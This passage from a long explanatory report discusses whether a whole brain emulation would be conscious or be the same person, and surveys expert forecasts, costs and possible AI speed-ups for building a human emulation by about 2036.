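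Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied this to a very small computer. Their example, which also appears in *Only what exists can cause* (2022), starts with a unified system of four logic gates, the simple switching circuits that make up processors. A computer of 117 gates reproduced the system's behaviour perfectly but scored zero as a whole. Parts of the computer did form small unified systems, but these would have been the same whatever it was simulating.

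In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch suspected that a computer running a detailed brain model would break up into many tiny systems with very little integrated information, because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. They were extrapolating, since nobody can calculate integrated information for a machine that size. The theory doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that an artificial brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as a natural brain's do.

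The most damaging reply is that the theory has to accept Anna's switch. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) objects that her experience could then change dramatically without her being able to notice. Supporters can answer that her reports are no longer trustworthy. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) responds to a related argument in a similar way, arguing that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, but the altered system would lack that check. This answer is consistent, but it means that a person could stop having experiences while everything she thought and said about them stayed the same.

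Kanai and Ma question the theory's rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail, the one at which it is most integrated. Without that rule, a computer might also be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever its gates were doing. They don't claim that the rule is false, but they show how much the theory's conclusion about emulations depends on it.

### Does a mind have to be alive?

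Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. In the standard theory of computing, only the order of the steps matters, not how long they take, but a brain may also depend on exact timing, continuous electric fields and chemicals that drift between cells. Digital computers can generally only approximate such processes. Seth thinks consciousness may also need particular materials, as other biological functions such as digestion do. He warns that people too readily attribute minds to anything that uses language, a tendency that would be hard to resist with an emulation that spoke like a dead friend.

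He doesn't think life has to be based on carbon, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or lifelike.

Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Kanai and Ma ask what living material contributes that nothing else could. If electric fields affect how neurons fire, for example, an emulation without them will behave wrongly, and its builders can look for the error and add the fields. If the fields affect experience but not behaviour, Seth's view faces the same difficulty as in the case of the fading Anna. Inexactness also seems a fairly weak objection, because a living brain doesn't respond identically twice, and the 2008 definition of emulation already allows errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

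### Which hardware each view would accept

| View | Cluster of ordinary AI chips | Hardware with a separate physical part for each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Yes, if the organisation matches | Yes, if the organisation matches |
| Kanai and Ma | Possibly, if the chips physically carry out the brain's organisation | Possibly, on the same condition |
| Searle | Not merely by running a program | Only if the parts have the brain's causal powers |
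| Integrated information theory | No | Yes, if the parts affect one another as neurons do |
| Seth | Unlikely | More plausible, especially if the hardware is lifelike |

Kanai and Ma also assume that consciousness depends on organisation, which they don't claim to have proved. None of these views gives a reason to prefer the ordinary chips to the second kind of hardware. Someone unsure which view is right would therefore have a reason to pay more for a machine built like a brain, even if both machines behaved identically.

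### What could a test show about consciousness?

Evidence changes the odds that an emulation is conscious according to a simple rule:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if conscious) / P(result if not conscious)

An exact functional copy of a person would say that it was conscious whether or not it was, so its saying so is not evidence either way. The same is true of tests of behaviour, recall and simulated neural activity, which can show that the copy is accurate but not that it feels anything.

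Chalmers suggests that surgeons could in principle install the switch in a real person. He expects the person to report no change, and thinks this would be hard to dispute as evidence, though not proof. The report seems to be weaker evidence than that, because any exact replacement would produce it, and a report of a change would only show that the replacement wasn't exact. The experiment therefore can't support the principle, since no result could have counted against it.

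Some results would still help answer the question. If a model matched the brain only after its builders added electric fields or exact timing, those features would be part of the organisation that Chalmers says must be preserved. Engineers could analyse a machine's circuits to see whether it met the conditions of integrated information theory, though this wouldn't show whether the theory was true. Comparing living people's brain activity with what they report could make one theory more credible than another. But every human brain has both the right organisation and living cells, so such experiments have trouble separating the effects of the two.

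### Would the emulation be Anna?

An emulation that is conscious and remembers Anna's life might still not be Anna. Chalmers points out that a molecule-for-molecule twin of Anna would also have her organisation and her kind of experiences, but if Anna died, she would not survive as the twin. Having the same organisation is therefore not enough to make someone the same person.

He sets out one argument on each side. In the first, a scan leaves Anna's brain unharmed, and she walks out of the scanner while her emulation starts up in the next room. It seems natural to call her Anna and the emulation a copy. If the emulation isn't Anna in that case, it is hard to see why destroying her brain would turn it into her.

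The second argument returns to gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1 percent of Anna's brain with silicon each month for 100 months. She seems to be the same person each month as the month before, so the fully silicon Anna is still Anna. The surgeons could do this over hours, then minutes, then all at once, and there is no obvious speed at which the procedure would start to kill her. A sceptic can answer that a person survives the change from one brain to another only because of the intermediate stages. A ship whose owners replace every plank over the years is arguably still the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is not.

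Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive having their brains destroyed and emulated, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to do it. He is fairly confident that people would survive gradual replacement, especially if they stayed conscious throughout. The slicing method that Sandberg and Bostrom expected to come first has no intermediate stages, so it would not be gradual replacement.

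Philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilt her from new matter, a case similar to emulation. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 percent leaned towards thinking she would survive, and 31 percent thought she would die. Among those who think survival depends on psychological continuity, such as preserved memories, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who think it depends on a living brain or body.

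### Two copies and Parfit's answer

A finished scan is a file, so its owners could start two emulations from it. Both would wake up remembering Anna's life, and by evening they would have different memories of the day. If each were strictly identical to Anna, they would have to be identical to each other, and they aren't. One theory holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, but these two emulations are equally closely related to Anna.

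Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, argued in 1984 that identity is not what matters in such cases. He discussed a person whose brain hemispheres end up in separate living bodies. In his view, neither resulting person is identical to the original, but both are related to her in the way that makes survival worth caring about. Chalmers extends the idea to uploading, which Parfit did not write about. On this view, Anna would not need to ask before her scan which emulation would be her, because both would continue her memories, character and plans.

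Tests of private memories and personality bear directly on this kind of continuity. If an emulation could recall nothing that Anna had kept to herself, anyone who held Parfit's view would have good reason to think that much of what mattered had been lost. Someone who thinks that survival requires a living brain would conclude that Anna did not survive her brain's death, whatever the tests showed.

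No test could pick out one of the two copies as the real Anna, since both would at first give the same answers. People could use records to establish exactly what happened to her brain and to every copy of the file, and still disagree about whether she had survived.

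## Could a human emulation exist within about ten years?

A human emulation probably won't exist within ten years. None of the main forecasts puts one before the late 2040s. The most optimistic estimates for each step add up to a date of about 2035, but only if all the work were fully funded from today and nothing went wrong. The best reason to think it could still happen is that advanced AI might take over much of the work people do now, though it would do much less to shorten the steps that depend on tissue, microscopes and animals.

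### Forecasts and what they count as an emulation

Forecasters mean quite different things by "emulation", so the table below gives a definition with each date. Schons published his forecast in January 2026, and the Allen Institute and Eon Systems announced theirs later that year. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, 173 people had answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) by October 2025.

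| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | 2029 to 2034 (fly or young fish) | 2030s | Late 2040s | A generic brain in a virtual body, with plasticity |
| Allen Institute | 2029 to 2034 (fly or young fish) | No date | "A few decades away" | A model that behaves as the brain does for the same reasons |
| Eon Systems | Claimed in 2026 (fly) | By March 2028 | No date | A copy of a real brain, neuron by neuron |
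| Median neuroscientist | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 | Behaviour that nobody could tell from the original's |
| Metaculus | No date | No date | November 2073 | A human brain "successfully emulated in full" |

Schons and the Allen Institute are not independent sources, because the institute's article describes a report that Schons led and an institute scientist helped write. Schons calls his figures optimistic. He expects the first convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions, if a small-animal emulation succeeds first. But he thinks the mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. That puts the first human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

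Even then, he expects the first human emulation to be generic, because its builders would have to combine data from many brains. An emulation of Anna would come later, if at all.

Eon's plan is much more ambitious. According to The Decoder, the company wants to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. Nobody has a complete map of a mouse brain, and the McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect one to take another 10 to 15 years. Eon would therefore have to fill in most of the wiring with statistical rules, as the builders of the largest rat and human simulations did. Its model would not meet the minimum for connectivity, even if it had the right number of neurons.

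Bettors in one small market were more hopeful than most experts. *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* gave a 10 percent chance of success before 2040. Its strict definition of success requires scanning at least 90 percent of a brain's synapses, neurons and glia, and producing software that preserves memory and personality. The estimate is weak evidence because the market uses play money and few people had bet on it.

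### What neuroscientists think

The survey ran from August to October 2024. The researchers emailed scientists who had published on engrams (the physical traces of memories in the brain) and people listed in the booklets of a computational neuroscience conference. They received 33 replies from 273 working addresses in the engram group and 279 from 3,830 in the conference group. Of those 312 people, 230 finished the survey.

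Participants gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. These are the median answers:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median participant therefore puts the chance of a human emulation by 2036 well below 10 percent. The 2125 date is approximate because the survey had no option between 2095 and 2125.

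The survey's respondents expect a worm emulation in 2045, while Schons expects one of a fly or fish by 2034. The survey's date is later partly because its definition requires behaviour indistinguishable from the animal's. The worm is also unusually hard to record. Schons points out that its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

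The survey also asked whether a preserved brain holds enough information for an emulation:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Could someone in principle read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its biomolecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| Do connections and synaptic strengths hold long-term memories, more than molecular or subcellular details do? | 70.5% agreed |
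| Would a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation keep enough information to decode some memories? | Median probability 41% |
| Could such a brain yield an emulation with the animal's long-term memories, using recordings only from other animals of its species? | Median probability 40% |
| Could it do so with recordings from the same animal? | Median probability 62% |

The questions assumed perfect preservation, which a real human brain would often not have. The rise from 40 to 62 percent also matters for people, because nobody can make detailed recordings across a living human brain.

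The median estimate was 41 percent, but few participants gave answers near it, because most answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. Participants also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them. Their own estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with their guesses about everyone else's. The engram specialists were more doubtful than the conference group, with a median of 30 percent against 50 percent, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance.

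The 70.5 percent figure also overstates the agreement about synapses. Most participants thought that reading a memory would require measuring at least some individual biomolecules, which electron microscope maps mostly don't show. As one reason for doubt, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention that the tiny bumps on neurons that receive many of their synapses can disappear when brain tissue gets cold. The bumps can then return in the same places as the tissue warms up, so something else must record where they were.

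Low response rates could have biased the results. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have disproportionately attracted emulation enthusiasts. One of the researchers works at the European Biostasis Foundation and another has written a book on why people should abolish death, so both have an interest in the subject. Knowing how memory works also doesn't make someone good at predicting technology a century ahead.

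### Earlier schedules

In July 2009, Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, told an audience in Oxford that his team could build a human brain in ten years. The project's model of rat cortex has about one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain.

In 2013, the European Union began funding Markram's next proposal, the Human Brain Project, as a ten-year flagship programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised its narrow aims and its management and threatened a boycott. After an outside review, Markram lost his leading role, and the project concentrated on brain atlases, databases and computing tools. It ended in 2023, having spent about €600 million. Researchers still use those tools, but the project did not produce a working simulation of a human brain.

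Markram's prediction was more accurate about computers than about data. The Fudan team simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, only five years after his deadline, but had no wiring map to use in the simulation. A forecast based on faster computers would have been nearly right about when a simulation could reach that size, but would have left out most of the problem.

Some forecasts about mapping have been too pessimistic. In 2023, Wellcome estimated that a mouse map would take up to 17 years, and Schons thought emulation was absurd when he read the report. He changed his mind partly because Google released much faster tracing software two years later. Mapping schedules still slip, though. Schons wrote in January 2026 that the makers of the zebrafish map expected to finish it that year, but the version they released was preliminary.

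This record is a reason to trust forecasts about brain maps more than forecasts about working models. Mapping has a clear end point and a measurable cost per neuron. State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 projects that this cost will fall towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost about $70 million and a human brain about $86 billion. Nobody has charted progress in understanding how brains learn in a similar way.

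### A path to 2036

A human emulation would require at least five steps. The table below starts in late 2026 and lists the shortest and longest durations that the sources support for each step. Several of these durations come from the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*. The sources give no estimate for building and testing the human model, so that row relies on assumptions.

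| Step | Optimistic | Cautious | Can it overlap with other steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated emulation of a small animal | 3 years (Schons) | 8 years (Schons) | Yes, with the mouse map |
| Complete mouse map | 5 years (Schons) | 17 years (Wellcome) | Yes, it could start now |
| Mouse model that learns | 16 months (memo) | 10 years (Schons's extra time for the mouse) | Only partly, because it needs the map |
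| Human scan | 1 year (memo) | 5 years (memo) | Yes, but an early scan might miss something essential |
| Human model and testing | 1 year (assumed) | 5 years (assumed) | Hardly at all |
| **Total, with the small animal and mouse map overlapping** | **About 8 years, to early 2035** | **37 years, to late 2063** | |

The optimistic total fits within ten years, but it's misleading. The 16 months for a learning mouse model, though at the slower end of the memo's estimate, assumes help from superintelligent AI. The one-year human scan needs about 16,000 microscopes, and nobody has yet shown that this kind of microscope can do the job.

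The schedule also assumes that the mouse map starts immediately. The current American programme aims only to have the infrastructure for one by 2033. If a five-year mapping project started then, it would finish in 2038, two years after the whole schedule is supposed to end.

All the optimistic estimates also have to come true together. Suppose each of the four steps that determine the total (everything except the small animal) has an even chance of going as quickly as hoped, and each chance is independent. Then

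chance that all four do = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6 percent

In reality, the steps' chances of success are linked. Much better AI would speed up several steps at once, making complete success more likely than this suggests, while an unknown biological mechanism could hold back both the mouse and human emulations. A delay of a year or so in one step would still leave time to finish before the end of 2036.

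The learning mouse model is the least certain step, partly because researchers can't record a whole mouse brain to check it. In the 1980s, according to Schons, electrodes sampled about five cells 200 times per second, or 1,000 measurements per second. Optical methods now sample a million cells about 20 times per second, or 20 million measurements. (Schons calls this a 1,000-fold increase, but his figures give 20,000.) Sampling every neuron 200 times per second would take 14 billion measurements per second in a mouse and 17 trillion in a human. If progress continued at the same rate,

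years needed = 40 × log(increase needed) / log(20,000)

If the trend continued, the 700-fold increase needed for a mouse would take about 26 years, and the 860,000-fold increase needed for a human would take about 55. Physical limits would probably stop the trend much earlier, so researchers would have to infer most of the activity from structure and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

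### Which parts AI could speed up

AI would help most with judging data or choosing what to do next, and less where researchers have to wait for a chemical reaction or an animal.

| Work | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons | Nearly all of the human correction | Producing the images |
| Fitting models | The search for values that match the data | Making recordings that can tell good models from bad ones |
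| Finding the rules of learning | The choice of experiments | Growing neurons, which takes 1 to 3 months per batch |
| Scanning | Planning, quality control and some handling of tissue | Fixing, expanding and staining, which take at least several weeks |
| Testing learning | The analysis of behaviour | Waiting for an animal to learn |

Experts would need 300 billion hours to correct the tracing of a whole human brain at the pace they managed in the human cortex sample. Software has already reduced that time considerably, and the memo predicts that advanced AI will eliminate the need for manual correction.

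A simple formula shows why the whole project would speed up by less:

total time = physical time + other time / speed-up

Suppose a ten-year project involves four years of physical work and six years of analysis and planning. AI that did the analysis and planning ten times faster would cut the total to 4.6 years, and even infinitely fast AI would cut it only to four. Schons similarly doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. He adds that much of the skill in handling tissue comes from years of practice and isn't written down.

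AI might avoid some of the physical work of growing neurons by simulating a synapse molecule by molecule to work out how it changes with use. This currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as a laboratory experiment. In one case, simulating about 1,000 molecules at a single synapse for ten seconds took about 2,400 processor-core hours. At that rate, simulating an hour of activity would take almost 100 core-years, and learning can take much longer than an hour.

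But a simulation shows the molecules at every moment, not just one. AI could also invent much faster ways of running simulations, but it can't make a neuron mature overnight. Researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

### How soon after general AI?

The memo estimates how long an emulation would take if AI could already do all the intellectual work better than people. Its schedule has three parts: 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons respond and change, 2 to 4 months to scan, emulate and check a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human. These add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo's very optimistic total is about 6 months, slightly less than the sum of its shortest estimates, and its realistic total is more than a year.

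Even 20 months may be too short. A scan that would take 16,000 microscopes a full year would require 48,000 to finish in four months, or 96,000 to finish in two. Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable instruments worldwide each year. Factories would have to start building the microscopes before anyone knew which molecules to image, even though learning this is the main reason to test mice first.

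The schedule also seems to allow too little time for testing. An emulation on current hardware could run at most about five times faster than real time, so simulating one year of learning would take more than ten weeks, and the mice used for comparison would need the full year. The schedule includes no time for testing the human emulation after the scan. At five times normal speed, checking that a copy of Anna stayed stable for ten years would take two years, and any fault might mean starting again.

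These problems make the memo's detailed schedule less convincing than its broader conclusion that emulation could come several years after general AI, but probably not several months after. Its author expects general AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. If general AI arrived at the end of 2031, the 20-month schedule plus a year of human testing would finish in the second half of 2034. If it arrived at the end of 2035, even the shortest version would finish in 2037. Whether a human emulation could exist within about ten years therefore depends as much on when general AI arrives as on neuroscience, and forecasts of that date vary widely.

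Metaculus forecasters are much more sceptical. In December 2024, 49 of them put the chance at 1.5 percent on the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, with individual answers ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent. They may have been thinking of AI that only just matches people, whereas the memo's schedule requires far more capable AI. They may also have doubted that anyone would bother to build an emulation. The memo argues that AI would do almost any mental work far more cheaply, so only someone who specifically wanted a human mind would have a reason to pay for one.

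In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, forecasters put the chance that emulation will come before other human-level AI at 1 percent. To qualify, the emulated human must be functioning, lasting and sane. Forecasters expect a human emulation in 2073, which seems to allow for a long period beforehand in which AI is already as capable as people.

### More optimistic and more sceptical replies

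Optimists think faster scanning could remove much of the physical delay. In the online discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one participant cites an estimate that X-rays from a particle accelerator could scan a whole human brain in about a year. Today's X-ray scans come close to that speed only at resolutions too coarse to show synapses, so the estimate depends on far faster scanning, many beams, or both.

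The memo's author is also sceptical of X-rays. He describes a method that reaches a resolution finer than 40 nanometres without slicing the tissue, but it has covered only pieces tens of micrometres across and, at its current speed, would take millions of years to scan a human brain. He doubts that even a superintelligent AI would find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, because any method has to extract petabytes of information from throughout the tissue. But he admits that he hasn't tried very hard to think of alternatives, so his doubt is a weak basis for ruling out inventions by an AI much more capable than any person, though a new method would still have to be built and tested.

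Sceptics doubt that a better scan would be enough. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* argues against the idea that an emulation could work without anyone understanding the brain. One of its puzzles is why certain neurons in a mouse's hearing centre have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. A builder who doesn't know what these receptors do can't easily tell whether the model has them right. For example, if they mattered only when a mother heard her young, tests on other mice would never reveal a mistake in the model.

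This is a serious objection to the 16-month mouse model. AI could help by suggesting what each part is for, but experimenters would still have to create the situations in which that part matters. The objection is less serious for an emulation that only has to hold a short conversation, because its builders could accept errors in rare situations.

The need to label more molecules could also lengthen the scan. Schons warns that an accurate model might require labelling hundreds of different molecules, not just a few. Expansion microscopy can show four to six in each pass, and about 20 over several rounds of staining. Labelling 200 at five per pass would take 40 passes, well beyond what the method can do now. If 40 passes became possible, a one-year scan would take 40 years with the same 16,000 microscopes, or require 640,000 microscopes to finish in a year.

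### What money could change

Brain emulation receives very little money compared with AI. By the memo's estimate, the field receives tens of millions of dollars a year, so $1 billion would equal roughly 10 to 50 years of current spending. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe a small field, which couldn't spend that much quickly because hiring, training and building laboratories would take years.

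The memo estimates that investing $100 million before general AI arrives would bring emulation forward by only about a week, mainly because advanced AI would redo most of the work better. This is a guess, and it applies only if such AI arrives and people use it for emulation. If AI progress stalled before then, the same money could matter much more.

Spending on the scale of AI research would change the prospects. The microscopes for a one-year human scan would cost about $4 billion, and a very large study of how synapses change might cost $10 billion. Adding Schons's $1 billion for a mouse brings the total to about $15 billion, a small part of the hundreds of billions now going into AI. The real cost would be higher because this total leaves out much of the work on the human brain.

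With that much money, researchers could run steps in parallel and repeat the ones that failed. They could build microscopes early, test several rival theories of learning at once, and scan more than one human brain in case the first scan missed something. If the money shortened the mouse map in the cautious schedule from 17 years to five and the human scan from five years to one, the total would fall from 37 years to 24, ending in about 2050. The mouse model would then have to wait for the small-animal emulation instead of the map. Fifteen of the 24 years would go into building and testing the mouse and human models, which depend on knowledge that money alone can't provide.

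Some people oppose spending that money. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial progress would be dangerous, because developers could use what it revealed about the brain to make AI more powerful long before anyone had an emulation. The memo's rough calculation is that $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI by only about a day. If that's right, the danger from a modest project is small, but the calculation is a much weaker guide to the danger from a programme costing hundreds of times more.

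Schons proposes first spending about $100 million on flies or young fish, including experiments on plasticity and neuromodulators. This looks sensible because it could show which molecules to measure before anyone built thousands of microscopes to look for them, though it wouldn't produce a human emulation by 2036.
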